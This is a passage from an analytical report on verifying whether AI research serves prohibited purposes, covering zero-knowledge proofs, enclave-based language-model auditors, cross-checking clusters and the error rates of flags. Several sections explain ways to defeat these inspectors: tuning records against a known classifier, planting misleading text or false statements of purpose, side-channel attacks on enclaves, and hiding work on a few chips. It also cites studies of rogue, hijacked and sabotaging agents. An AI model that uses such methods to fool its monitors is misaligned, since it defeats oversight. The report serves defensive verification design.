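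Tests of the original model wouldn't be enough either, because the proof covers a whole-number version of it. Solberg found that his version of a 32-billion-parameter model ranked the same token first as the original did in 86.3% of positions. His versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, so their judgements may be about as good. The parties would still have to test the version they intended to use.

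The company would also have a copy of the classifier, since it must run the classifier to make the proof, so it could test draft records in private until one passed. In the running case, a team that wanted a stronger general-purpose model could keep rewording its instruction and its agents' notes without changing the experiments. The verifier could make this harder by collecting commitments as the work happened and choosing the classifier months later. The company could then no longer tune its records to a particular classifier, though it could still write every record with an inspector in mind.

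Hiding the classifier from the company would require a different technique, such as secure multi-party computation, in which two parties jointly compute an answer without showing each other their inputs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that secure multi-party computation adds a lot of overhead, much of it from communication between the parties.

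Long records are a further difficulty. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or two or three pages of text, and Solberg tested Sable on up to 16,384. A longer record would have to go through the classifier in pieces, and the evidence of purpose may lie in a connection between pieces, such as an instruction on the first day and a handover to another team a month later. C could carry a summary from each piece to the next, but then the verdict would depend on what the summaries left out.

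### What the proofs cost

The most obvious objection to this construction used to be that the proofs took too long to compute. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. It ran on one A100, an Nvidia chip from the generation before the H100. At that rate, a record of a million tokens would take about 4.5 days to prove.

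*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs on an ordinary processor, though they tested it on GPT-2, a model about a hundred times smaller. The 2026 systems are much faster. The table applies each system's reported speed to a million-token record. The comparison is rough because it ignores the links between pieces, and the models and hardware differ.

| System | Model | Hardware | Reported proving time | Time for a million tokens |
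|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 4.5 days |
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million parameters | 16-core processor | 21.8 s for about 32 tokens | 7.9 days |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion parameters | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 6.3 hours |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion in use per token | One H100 | 223 s for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 2.5 hours |

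The times come from Solberg's comparison of the systems. Qu and colleagues do not state how many tokens they proved, so the zkGPT row uses the number that Xia and colleagues inferred from the size of the matrices. Sable's time excludes the overhead of zero knowledge, which Solberg has not yet added.

FlashProve's speed depends on handling many prompts together. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different way of checking a model's output, cites 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove one token after a single 1,024-token prompt. Counting the prompt's tokens, that is about 16 hours per million. This is still much faster than VerInf, an earlier system, which needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At that rate, a million tokens would take VerInf more than a year and a half.

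FlashProve's main benchmark covers proofs of only one output token per request, but that may be enough for a one-word verdict. At the price Solberg gives for renting his chip, running Sable over a million-token record would cost about $16, so money is no longer a serious obstacle to checking a single suspicious project.

Checking every record would still take a lot of computing power. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform produced a million tokens a day (an assumption, since the company gave no figure), proving a classifier's reading of all their records at FlashProve's batched speed would occupy about 3,150 H100s around the clock. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much computation as running the model normally. A verifier would probably ask for proofs about a random sample of records instead.

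Proving the experiments themselves is even harder. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step. The 40 runs need about 14 hours on 16 H100s. If the same ratio held, proving them would take about 19 months on those chips. *zkLLMPoT* avoids much of this work by testing the finished model, but its proving times are sums of times measured for separate operations, not timings of a complete proof.

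### What the program itself gives away

Anything written into C is public, and this usually includes the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. Infobae reports that FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and that the time taken to make a proof could leak information about the weights. Song wants to hide the architecture as well, but the current version of his system still fixes the architecture's rough dimensions, and he leaves fuller hiding for later. Solberg intends the current version of Sable for models whose weights are already public.

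A public architecture would be harmless in the classifier query, because both sides already have the classifier. The record needs protection, but it would be the prompt, and FlashProve and Sable both require the verifier to see the prompt. Song's design allows hidden prompts. The computation is much the same whichever part of it is secret, so the figures in the table are probably a fair guide to the computation needed, although they come from systems built for a different purpose.

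The problem is worse when the secret is a training method. A proof that the 40 runs produced the logged results would require C to contain the training procedure, so publishing C would reveal the method. Some proof systems avoid this by making C a general-purpose virtual processor, so that the training code can be part of the secret w, though this usually takes more computation. The verifier would then know that some program had produced the results, but would again need a rule or a classifier to apply to the hidden code to find out whether it contained a prohibited method.

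## Letting a language model read the secret record and report only a verdict

A zero-knowledge proof works only for a question that somebody has already turned into a program. Some designers would instead put a language model in a secure enclave with the research record, let it read whatever it needs, and release only its answer to the verifier. Such a model works more like a human auditor. It could compare the instruction that started the 40 runs with the notes the agents wrote a week later, notice a mismatch, and look for the meeting where somebody changed the plan.

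Proving a classifier's answer is another way to have a model read the record, but today's proof systems can cover only short passages at a time. A model in an enclave runs normally and can search a large record file by file. In exchange, the verifier gives up mathematical certainty and has to trust that the hardware is sound, that the intended model produced the answer, that the model interpreted the research correctly, and that nothing in the record distorted its answer.

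### From a question to a one-word answer

Rowstron's *Agentic Witnessing*, which describes the "semantic gap" between proofs and human questions, offers a detailed three-part design of this kind. The verifier's agent plans the questions. The auditor, a language-model agent inside an enclave, reads the secret files and answers. The inspected party's server supplies the files the auditor requests.

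An audit of the 40 runs would go like this:

1. The company signs a ticket that limits how many questions the verifier may ask (40, for example) and how many file requests the auditor may make for each question (perhaps 50).
2. The auditor starts up in the enclave. The hardware signs an attestation that covers the hash of the auditor's program, a key that the auditor has just generated, and the ticket. The program's source code is public, so both sides can check that the hash belongs to it.
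3. The company hashes every file in the record and sends the auditor the list. If it changes a file after that, the hash no longer matches and the audit stops.
4. The verifier's agent asks a question, such as whether the team that received the final report also trains general-purpose models. The auditor lists, searches and reads files until it can answer.
5. A simple filter lets only four words out of the enclave: true, false, unsure or error. The verifier receives one of these with a signed certificate and no reasons.

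During the fourth step, the auditor and the company's server both keep a running hash of their exchange. If q is the auditor's latest request and a is the reply, each side computes

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the items end to end. The starting value, H₀, comes from the list of file hashes and the ticket. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can later remove or alter an exchange without changing the final hash, which both sides sign. The auditor also writes a full log of its reasoning. It encrypts this log with the company's key, and the verifier cannot read it unless the company agrees.

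Rowstron confirmed with two formal verification tools that, under the usual cryptographic assumptions, the protocol keeps the files secret and nobody can forge a certificate. These guarantees concern the messages and would hold even if the auditor answered every question wrongly.

To answer a broad question, the verifier's agent usually asks the auditor a series of narrow ones, using each answer to choose the next, and then writes an overall conclusion. The agent therefore has to draw that conclusion from narrow answers, without the context that the auditor can see. The verifier could instead ask the auditor directly what the research was for, but then the auditor would do all the weighing of evidence and the verifier could not follow any of it.

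### What the answers give away

Each answer is one of four options and so carries at most two bits of information, which means the answers to 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron points out that this is far too little to reconstruct a model's weights or a 256-bit secret key. Some of his test audits used as many as 54 questions, which raises the limit to 108 bits.

This limit protects large secrets better than small ones, and algorithmic secrets are often small. If a rival asks whether the new method changes the order in which a model sees its training documents, a single "true" could save the rival months of trying other ideas. Rowstron suggests letting the inspected party approve each question before the auditor answers it. The inspected party could then reject such a question, but it could also reject any question likely to expose a breach.

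The two sides could settle this by signing a complete plan before the record enters the enclave. The plan would fix the files to load, the exact wording of the question, the model, any ordinary code that runs alongside it, and the form of the answer. The enclave would run only that plan. An ordinary program could limit the output to one bit per run, however the model behaved. In the running example, the plan might load the records of both the safety team and the general-model team, ask whether either team used the method to train a general-purpose model, and release "yes" or "no".

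Both sides would probably insist on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because each would want to test it on invented records before accepting it as the judge. A public prototype of this arrangement runs end to end in a real enclave. In its worked example, a company learns only how many of a user's conversations concern work and how many are personal. The prototype is a demonstration and does not yet protect anybody's data, because anyone can sign in as either party and see what both have submitted. It also has not been tested by an opponent with a reason to break it.

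Much of the work would be negotiating what to ask the model. If the question is "Was this research intended to advance general-purpose AI?", the parties may dispute whose intention counts. They could agree more easily on "Did the general-model team use this method?", but that question is about an event rather than the purpose of the research.

### Whether the enclave can be trusted

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains which security guarantees an enclave can provide. The chip encrypts data before sending it from the processor core to ordinary memory, and it holds the encryption keys where no software can read them. The manufacturer certifies the key that the chip uses to sign attestations.

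The whole arrangement therefore depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer. If the chip comes from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, a Chinese company would have to believe that an American firm had not left a backdoor for the US government, and a Chinese verifier would have to believe that nobody could forge the attestation. Gloria Z regards the difficulty of auditing the hardware as the biggest problem with using enclaves in governance.

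The software is easier to examine, but someone still has to examine it, because an enclave keeps data private only while the data stays inside. In Gloria Z's example, a user runs a personal assistant in an enclave and has it send each prompt to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic receives the data even though the enclave works perfectly. A treaty inspector's program could leak a record in the same way if neither side had read its code.

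Commercial demand for enclaves may help with some of this. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use them to offer AI services in which, they say, even the company can't see what users type. Nvidia has added an enclave mode to the H100. Gloria Z hopes governments could build on this infrastructure instead of asking companies to install something used only for a treaty. Frontier models are still too large for a single enclave, so each would have to be split across several enclaves connected by encrypted links.

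Researchers have also shown that attackers can extract secrets from enclaves by observing side effects of the computation, a weakness that Rowstron acknowledges. The danger is greater in a treaty than in a commercial cloud. A cloud company that attacked its customers' enclaves would risk its business for little gain. Under a treaty, the inspected party may be a state that keeps the machine in its own building and can practise on identical chips for as long as it likes. If that state could forge an attestation, it could give itself a clean verdict, and a verifier that broke the enclave's secrecy could take the whole record.

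### Separate computers that must agree

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that the inspected party and the verifier are rival states, and avoids any chip that both would have to trust. It proposes at least three small computer clusters in an isolated room inside the inspected party's data centre. The inspected party trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The clusters differ in hardware, software and supply chain.

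The verifier picks a random sample of the traffic hashes from the devices on the network cables, and the inspected party supplies the matching data. A splitter made of fused glass fibre sends an identical copy to every cluster. The splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can easily inspect it. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the files, reruns the declared computation and screens the result for breaches.

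The clusters then compare their verdicts. If the verdicts match, the result goes out over a link that both sides can monitor. The result normally contains only the hashes the verifier asked about, but after a breach it can point to the suspicious data. If the verdicts differ, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. This lets the inspected party's cluster stop a leak and the verifier's cluster stop a false all-clear. A dishonest cluster could still leak one bit by deliberately returning a different verdict, so the overview recommends that the parties agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate.

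This works well for a question with one correct answer, such as whether the logged operations exceed a limit. It is harder with language models because different chips round numbers differently, and a small difference can change a model's output. The overview proposes recording the details that affect the arithmetic, including the hardware type, the software versions and the number of requests the chip processed together, and then reproducing the calculation exactly.

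If that works and all three clusters run the same model with the same instructions, their agreement would be good evidence that nobody had tampered with the computation. It would add no evidence that the model had judged correctly, because all three would make the same mistake. If each side brought its own model instead, agreement would be better evidence of a correct judgment. But different models would often disagree about borderline research, and under this design every disagreement blocks the answer and starts an investigation.

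The overview's open questions include how to install the clusters securely, how to power them and how to feed data into the room.

### Which model produced the answer

An attestation identifies the program in the enclave, which may or may not include the language model. Rowstron describes both arrangements. In the local one, a small open-weight model runs inside the enclave, so the hardware can attest to both the auditor and the model. In the remote one, the auditor sends the material to a larger model at an outside company, and the attestation covers the auditor but not what the outside company does.

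Rowstron tested the remote arrangement, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because larger models judge code better. The inspected party supplies the account key for the outside model and, in his prototype, can also choose the model. That makes sense when a company already has a confidentiality contract with a provider. Under a treaty, however, the inspected company could choose the model that judges it, and it would have to send its unpublished training methods to a firm that might be a competitor.

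Rowstron also ran the auditor on an ordinary desktop processor without enclave features and simulated the enclave and its attestation in software. His experiments therefore provide evidence about how well a model can judge secret code, but they don't test the security of the finished system. He expects AI companies to offer their large models inside enclaves soon, which would remove much of the compromise.

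### How well the auditor understood 21 codebases

For his main experiment, Rowstron took 21 computer science papers with published code, most of them from major conferences. He treated the code as secret and had the verifier's agent answer five questions about each codebase. In a second round, he gave the agent a wrong paper picked at random from the same 21.

| Question about the code | Answers with the right paper | Answers with a wrong paper | Codebases whose answer changed |
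|---|---|---|---|
| Does it implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no | 20 |
| Is there good evidence that it produced the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 19 |
| Is it complete, and has someone tested it? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
| Are its cryptographic functions correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

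The system rejected every wrong paper. With the right papers, Rowstron expected a "yes" to each of the top two questions. Five of the 42 answers were not "yes", but he read the explanations and thought they were correct. In one case, the public code lacked the main components that the paper described. Each audit with the right paper took 20 to 85 minutes.

These results are encouraging, but picking a paper at random makes the test easy, because two random papers usually describe completely different systems. Versions A and B of the running case share every line of code. Rowstron ran a harder test by accident. An early draft of his own paper described limits on the number of questions, but he had not yet written those limits into the program. When he audited the program against the draft, the system reported that the limits were missing.

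The last three questions in the table are a better guide to purpose verdicts because they call for more judgement. None of them mentions the paper, so changing the paper should have made little difference, but 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron describes this as less than 20%, which is true only as a share of all 105 answers. He thinks the answers that changed were the most borderline. Research that could serve either safety or general capabilities would often be borderline too.

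Rowstron then gave Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, full access to the code and the papers and asked it to compare its own answers with the earlier verdicts. It agreed with all 42 answers to the top two questions and objected to 11 of the other 63. In three of those 11 cases, both systems had answered "yes" but disagreed on the explanation. Someone who received only the "yes" for a project called bpftime would not have known that the verifier's agent had concluded the code was mainly Python and had missed a large set of C++ tests.

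Another dispute shows a problem with letting only the auditor see the code while the verifier's agent relies on its answers. The agent warned about insecure random numbers in a project called NanoFlow. Gemini CLI found that the code contained no cryptography and used ordinary random numbers for machine learning, where they are suitable. The auditor may have answered every narrow question truthfully, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from the answers.

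The comparison with Gemini CLI measures how often two uses of one model agree, and both could be wrong in the same way. Gemini CLI used the same underlying model as the auditor, had access to the earlier verdicts, and needed hints from a human user, so it is not an independent standard of accuracy. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand. He advises people to read the full verdict and not to rely on the single word.

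### From what code does to what research is for

None of Rowstron's questions asks why somebody wrote the code. The other proposals for model inspectors do not fill this gap.

Scher would have an AI system screen all production and research code at declared organisations, and possibly their experiment logs and research documents. The documents would be essential for judging the research's purpose, since the code is the same in all three versions of the running case. Scher expects it to be difficult for outside inspectors to confirm that the right review took place every time, and to ensure that the reviewing model is good at the job, hard to manipulate and not trying to sabotage the verification. Companies already use AI tools to review code, but mostly to find bugs and security weaknesses.

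*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes an AI inspector that Hausenloy and Li built as a demonstration. Claude, with some supporting software, read measurements from AI chips, including power use, memory, clock speed and temperature. It returned a verdict, a level of confidence and the signals that supported the verdict. The demonstration classified whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one, and how large the model was, but not what the work was for. The same 40 runs on the same chips would produce the same measurements in versions A, B and C.

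The overview also mentions Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how customers use Claude. Clio reads conversations for their meaning and passes only general summaries to human staff. It has caught coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately does not let its findings trigger enforcement automatically.

None of these projects reports how often a model correctly identifies the purpose of AI research. METR's tagging of the Hugging Face attackers' motives came closer, but it has no reported error rate either. A useful test would give an inspector pairs of projects with identical code and different purposes, along with all the notes and messages a real company would have. The testers would need to know each project's true purpose from another source.

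### Lack of intelligence and lack of access

An inspector model can get a question wrong because it isn't intelligent enough or because it hasn't seen the evidence, and a better model helps only with the first problem.

The company might carelessly try to pass off version B as version A by putting an instruction about hazardous knowledge at the top of the record, even though the agents' notes repeatedly mention the shortage of training text for the next general-purpose model. A weak model might accept the instruction, but a stronger one would detect that the notes don't fit it, as a good human reader would.

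Even a perfect reader can't judge Version C from the safety team's record alone, because the evidence appears later, in the general-model team's files. The inspector needs those files too, and somebody has to know to include them.

In one of Rowstron's tests, the auditor found no good evidence that the code for Sarathi-Serve, a software system, had produced the results in its paper. The experiment scripts were missing from the codebase, and a search for the paper's main ideas found nothing. But the paper directed readers to a separate version of the code for reproducing the experiments, and the auditor apparently hadn't been given access to it. Its verdict was fair for the files it received, but a verifier who took it to mean that no code had produced the results could have been badly wrong.

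In Rowstron's design, the inspected party draws up the list of files. The hashes prevent it from changing a file once the audit has begun, but they can't reveal a file it left off the list. The system overview partly solves this problem because its hashes come from devices on the network cables and cover all traffic passing through them, whichever team sent it. The verifier would still have to ask about the right traffic. For version C, the verifier could repeat the question every few months and include any new project that had copied code from the original.

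Some evidence, such as an executive's unspoken plan for the result, is never recorded on a computer. When the verdict depends on such evidence, the model should answer "unsure", and the agreement would have to specify what happens next.

### Records written to mislead the inspector

The inspected party can also write text that causes a language model to give the wrong verdict. Rowstron accepts that his design can't prevent this, because the auditor has to read the company's files. He relies instead on deterrence, since the company must put any such text into the record before the audit starts, and the signed chain of hashes then preserves proof that the auditor read it. The verifier can also ask whether the files contain signs of manipulation.

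The deterrent depends on someone eventually reading the evidence. The company holds the key to the auditor's log and keeps the files on its own computers, so the verifier may have a signed hash of the proof but be unable to read the proof itself. In Rowstron's example of a commercial audit, a court could order the company to open the log. Rival states would need to write an equivalent power into their agreement.

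Using an open-weight model makes the problem worse because the company can test misleading text on its own copy, as it could with a classifier inside a proof. The parties could approve several models and let the enclave pick one at random, so a text would have to mislead all of them to pass reliably. Each side could also place its own secret filter in front of the model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also suggests re-inspecting old records with newer software.

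These defences work best against text that is recognisably an attack, but a false statement of purpose looks like any other sentence in a research record. The inspector may take it at face value, much as GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the attacking agents' viewpoint in METR's study. If the company disguises version B as version A and has its agents write their notes to match, a filter that searches for manipulation will find only ordinary research notes.

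## How much a one-word verdict proves

Suppose the model inspector reads the records of the 40 runs and releases the word "prohibited". The verifier could then ask for more information, which does little harm if the verdict is wrong. It could complain privately to the other government, but that would reduce goodwill and might prompt a guilty company to remove evidence from its files. Or it could announce that the other state has broken the agreement, which might lead others to impose sanctions or leave the agreement. Each step needs more confidence than the one before, so whether a query can "establish" that research was prohibited depends on which step its answer has to justify.

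Chemical weapons inspectors call their standard for the last step "reasonable grounds". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, OPCW (2026), applied it when it publicly concluded that a Syrian Arab Air Force helicopter had dropped the gas cylinder in a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in Syria. Its investigators describe the standard as common among international fact-finding bodies. For an earlier finding, OPCW (2020) weighed interviews, samples, laboratory results, remnants of munitions and expert advice together. "Reasonable grounds" doesn't correspond to an agreed percentage, so the calculations below assume 95% for a public finding.

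### From a flag to a probability

The sensitivity of a check is the share of prohibited research that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of permitted research that it wrongly flags. Baker and colleagues assess verification mechanisms on a similar pair of measures: the chance of quickly detecting a violation by a highly motivated major government, and the frequency of false alarms. To work out how likely a flagged project is to be prohibited, the verifier also needs to know how common prohibited projects are. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers:

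odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. It is how many times more likely a prohibited project is to be flagged than a permitted one.

In a hypothetical year, declared organisations run 1,000 projects, 10 of which are prohibited. The inspector correctly flags 90% of prohibited projects and wrongly flags 5% of permitted ones. Before the check, the odds that a given project is prohibited are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%.

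Counting the projects gives the same answer. The inspector flags 9 of the 10 prohibited projects and about 49 of the 990 permitted ones, so only 9 of about 58 flags are correct. It clears the other 942 or so projects, one of which is prohibited, so a cleared project has about a 0.1% chance of being prohibited.

A verifier with these results has good reason to look further, because it can concentrate on the 58 flagged projects instead of all 1,000. But about 85% of the flagged projects are innocent, so a flag is poor grounds for a complaint about any particular one.

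These error rates are realistic for some tasks. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of methods for catching AI agents that go rogue, a language-model judge had a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. About 8% of the test cases were rogue, so 60% of the judge's flags would be right. If only 1% were rogue, that figure would fall to about 15%. Judging the purpose of research may be harder than noticing that an agent has broken its instructions. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors caught 51% of planted sabotage but wrongly flagged 31% of honest research, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

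Nobody knows what share of projects would be prohibited, but it should be small if the agreement works. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative.

The odds before the flag can also differ greatly between projects. Suppose a whistleblower's account has already raised the odds that one project is prohibited from 1 to 99 to even. A flag from the same inspector then raises them to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%, which might be enough for a public finding. The whistleblower's account is still the stronger evidence, because it multiplied the odds by 99 and the flag multiplied them by 18. This calculation assumes that the inspector and the whistleblower have independent reasons for suspicion. If the same odd-looking memo misled them both, the flag would add much less.

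Without such outside evidence, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 1,900 for 95% of flags to be right. At a sensitivity of 90%, that requires a false positive rate of about 0.05%, or one false flag for every 2,000 permitted projects.

The verifier could try to reach that rate by requiring stronger signs of guilt before the inspector flags anything. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses systems that flag people who match several suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches makes false positives fall very quickly, but eventually the system flags almost nobody, guilty or innocent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes another limit, which applies to models that give suspicion scores. If a model scores suspicion from 0 to 10 and gives 2% of permitted projects a 10, any threshold that flags anything will have a false positive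 rate of at least 2%.

### When a second opinion helps

The verifier might ask a second inspector to check the 58 flagged projects. If the second inspector has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, its flag multiplies the odds that a project is prohibited by 18 again, and about 77% of the projects with two flags are prohibited. That might justify a private complaint. If the second inspector makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it flags the same 58 projects and the verifier learns nothing.

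Asking the same model again is closer to the second case. Repetition can reduce random variation in a model's answers about a borderline record. It does little to correct errors caused by a missing file, an ambiguous question or a convincing false note, because the model will probably make the same mistake each time.

Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect, because models from different companies tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each matched the labels 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the models always err together. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would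 have if their errors were independent.

Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. On a second set of questions, about safety, the three models were right only 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Two copies of a smaller model that differed only in their training seed also made correlated errors, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

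The table applies the 0.56 correlation to the illustrative example, on the assumption that it holds equally for permitted and prohibited projects. Nobody has measured the correlation for purpose verdicts.

| Checks that a project must fail | Prohibited projects flagged | Permitted projects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Two with identical errors | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
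| Two with an error correlation of 0.56 | 8.6 | 28.8 | 23% |
| Two with independent errors | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| One with a 0.05% false positive rate | 9 | 0.5 | 95% |

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 older models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

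*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with another kind of AI judge. The paper lists overly literal reading, similar training and unwritten conventions among the possible explanations, but its data can't separate them. Unwritten conventions would be a particular risk for verdicts about purpose. If an agreement doesn't specify whether the researcher's purpose or the company's counts, all the models might make the same wrong assumption.

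A weaker model's mistakes can be more independent of a frontier model's. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. If a small model had that accuracy on both permitted and prohibited projects and its errors were fully independent, requiring it to flag a project too would raise the share of correct flags from 15% to only about 26%. That is little better than adding a second frontier model with correlated errors. The verifier would probably gain more from a different kind of evidence, such as interviews with the people who received the results.

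### Measuring error rates without known violations

These calculations require error rates that would be hard to measure under a real agreement, because violations would be few and the people who knew about them would keep quiet.

The two states could build test records with known answers by asking research teams to carry out matched pairs of projects like versions A and B. The inspector would judge these records alongside ordinary permitted research. A small test would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the inspector caught 18 of 20 planted violations, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate was below 0.05%, the testers would need about 6,000 permitted projects without a single false flag.

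Permitted research is at least plentiful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* sets a monitor's threshold using only harmless cases, which fixes the false positive rate however rare misuse is. A treaty body could do the same with ordinary research records, but it would have to be sure they were harmless. Suppose 1% of them came from undetected prohibited research. An excellent inspector with an actual false positive rate of 0.05% would correctly flag most of that 1%, but the testers would count those flags as mistakes and estimate its false positive rate at almost 20 times the actual figure.

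Using another language model to label the test records would be cheap but misleading. Kim and colleagues scored models against a stronger model's answers instead of the true answers. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because their errors counted as correct whenever the stronger model had made the same error.

The choice of permitted projects also affects the result. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for AI agents that attackers had taken over. One detector did well on a standard measure: it ranked a hijacked run above an innocent one about 88% of the time. But when 2% of runs were hijacked and the detector was set to catch 80% of them, it produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. It also flagged innocent runs more often when they were of a kind chosen to be difficult. The study concludes that the mix of innocent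 cases affects the reliability of flags as much as the rarity of attacks does.

In AI research, the difficult innocent cases would include safety projects like version A. Suppose 100 of the 990 permitted projects are of this kind. The inspector could wrongly flag 1% of the other 890 and about 41% of the safety projects and still have an overall false positive rate of 5%. A test set with no safety projects would show a rate of 1%, so the verifier would expect nearly half of the inspector's flags to be right, when only 15% would be. Most of the false accusations would also be against teams working to make AI safe.

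Shared test cases would miss other problems too. Neither state is likely to contribute its most valuable secret methods, so the tests would use published or invented ones. The tests would include disguises the testers had thought of, while a cheating company would look for new ones. The company could also practise on shared cases. Each state could instead keep its own cases secret, but then neither could check the score the other reported.

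Experience with the agreement would correct some of these estimates. When investigators follow up a flag, they may learn whether it was right, but they learn nothing about the violations the inspector missed. To find those, they would also have to investigate cleared projects, about 940 for each violation at the rates in the example.

### A clean record and a clean programme

Even an inspector that never made mistakes would judge only the record it was given. A company that expected inspections could do its prohibited work elsewhere and keep a truthful record of everything else.

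Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has a prohibited programme, and a 70% chance that any such programme would be missing from the company's records. If the inspector with the error rates above clears those records, the chance of a prohibited programme falls only to about 7.5%. If every programme left a complete record, the same verdict would lower the chance to about 1%.

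For large training runs, the verifier can narrow this gap by accounting for how chips are used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a data centre registers its chips' activities, lets the verifier check the entries, and shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. This works less well for small violations. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s accounted for 99.9% of its computing, the remainder would equal 10 H100s. Those chips would need more than three years to reach the draft agreement's limit for a single training run, but they could support a lot of research.

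Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reached this result by using the papers that introduced 36 innovations to estimate the computing power each needed. The transformer experiments ran on a single machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and so didn't require training a whole model.

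Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later large-scale testing, so they understate what a real research programme would use. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the operations required also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware required about doubled each year. If those trends continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, which would be much easier to find. But Barnett adds that researchers facing strict limits would probably learn to work with less.

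A clean verdict is strongest as evidence about large, declared projects. A company could develop a method on a few hidden chips and move it to a declared data centre only when it needed a large run. An inspector there might recognise the new method without finding any trace of the research that produced it.

### Deterrence and the excuse of a false alarm

A verifier may not need to prove every violation if the risk of exposure deters states from cheating. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007) formalized this idea for cryptographic protocols. A "covert adversary" will cheat if it can, but doesn't want to be caught. A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if it exposes successful cheating with probability at least ε.

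Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, work out how large ε must be. Let H be the value of following the rules, C the value of cheating successfully, and F the value of getting caught. Honesty pays if

ε > (C − H) ÷ (C − F).

If H is 0, C is 10 and F is −40, a 20% chance of exposure is enough. If exposure is public and is much worse for the cheater, say F is −190, a 5% chance is enough.

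*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies this reasoning to rival states. A state's covert cheating fails if the verifier catches it once, so the verifier can check random samples and combine several imperfect methods. An inspector that caught only 30% of prohibited projects would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. That figure assumes the inspector misses each project independently, but a company that found one reliable disguise could use it for all ten.

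Repeated checks also flag innocent companies. With a false positive rate of 5%, an honest company with 100 projects checked each year should expect five false flags a year and has a 99% chance of at least one. If a single flag brought a penalty, the company would be punished almost every year despite following the rules, and would have much less reason to follow them.

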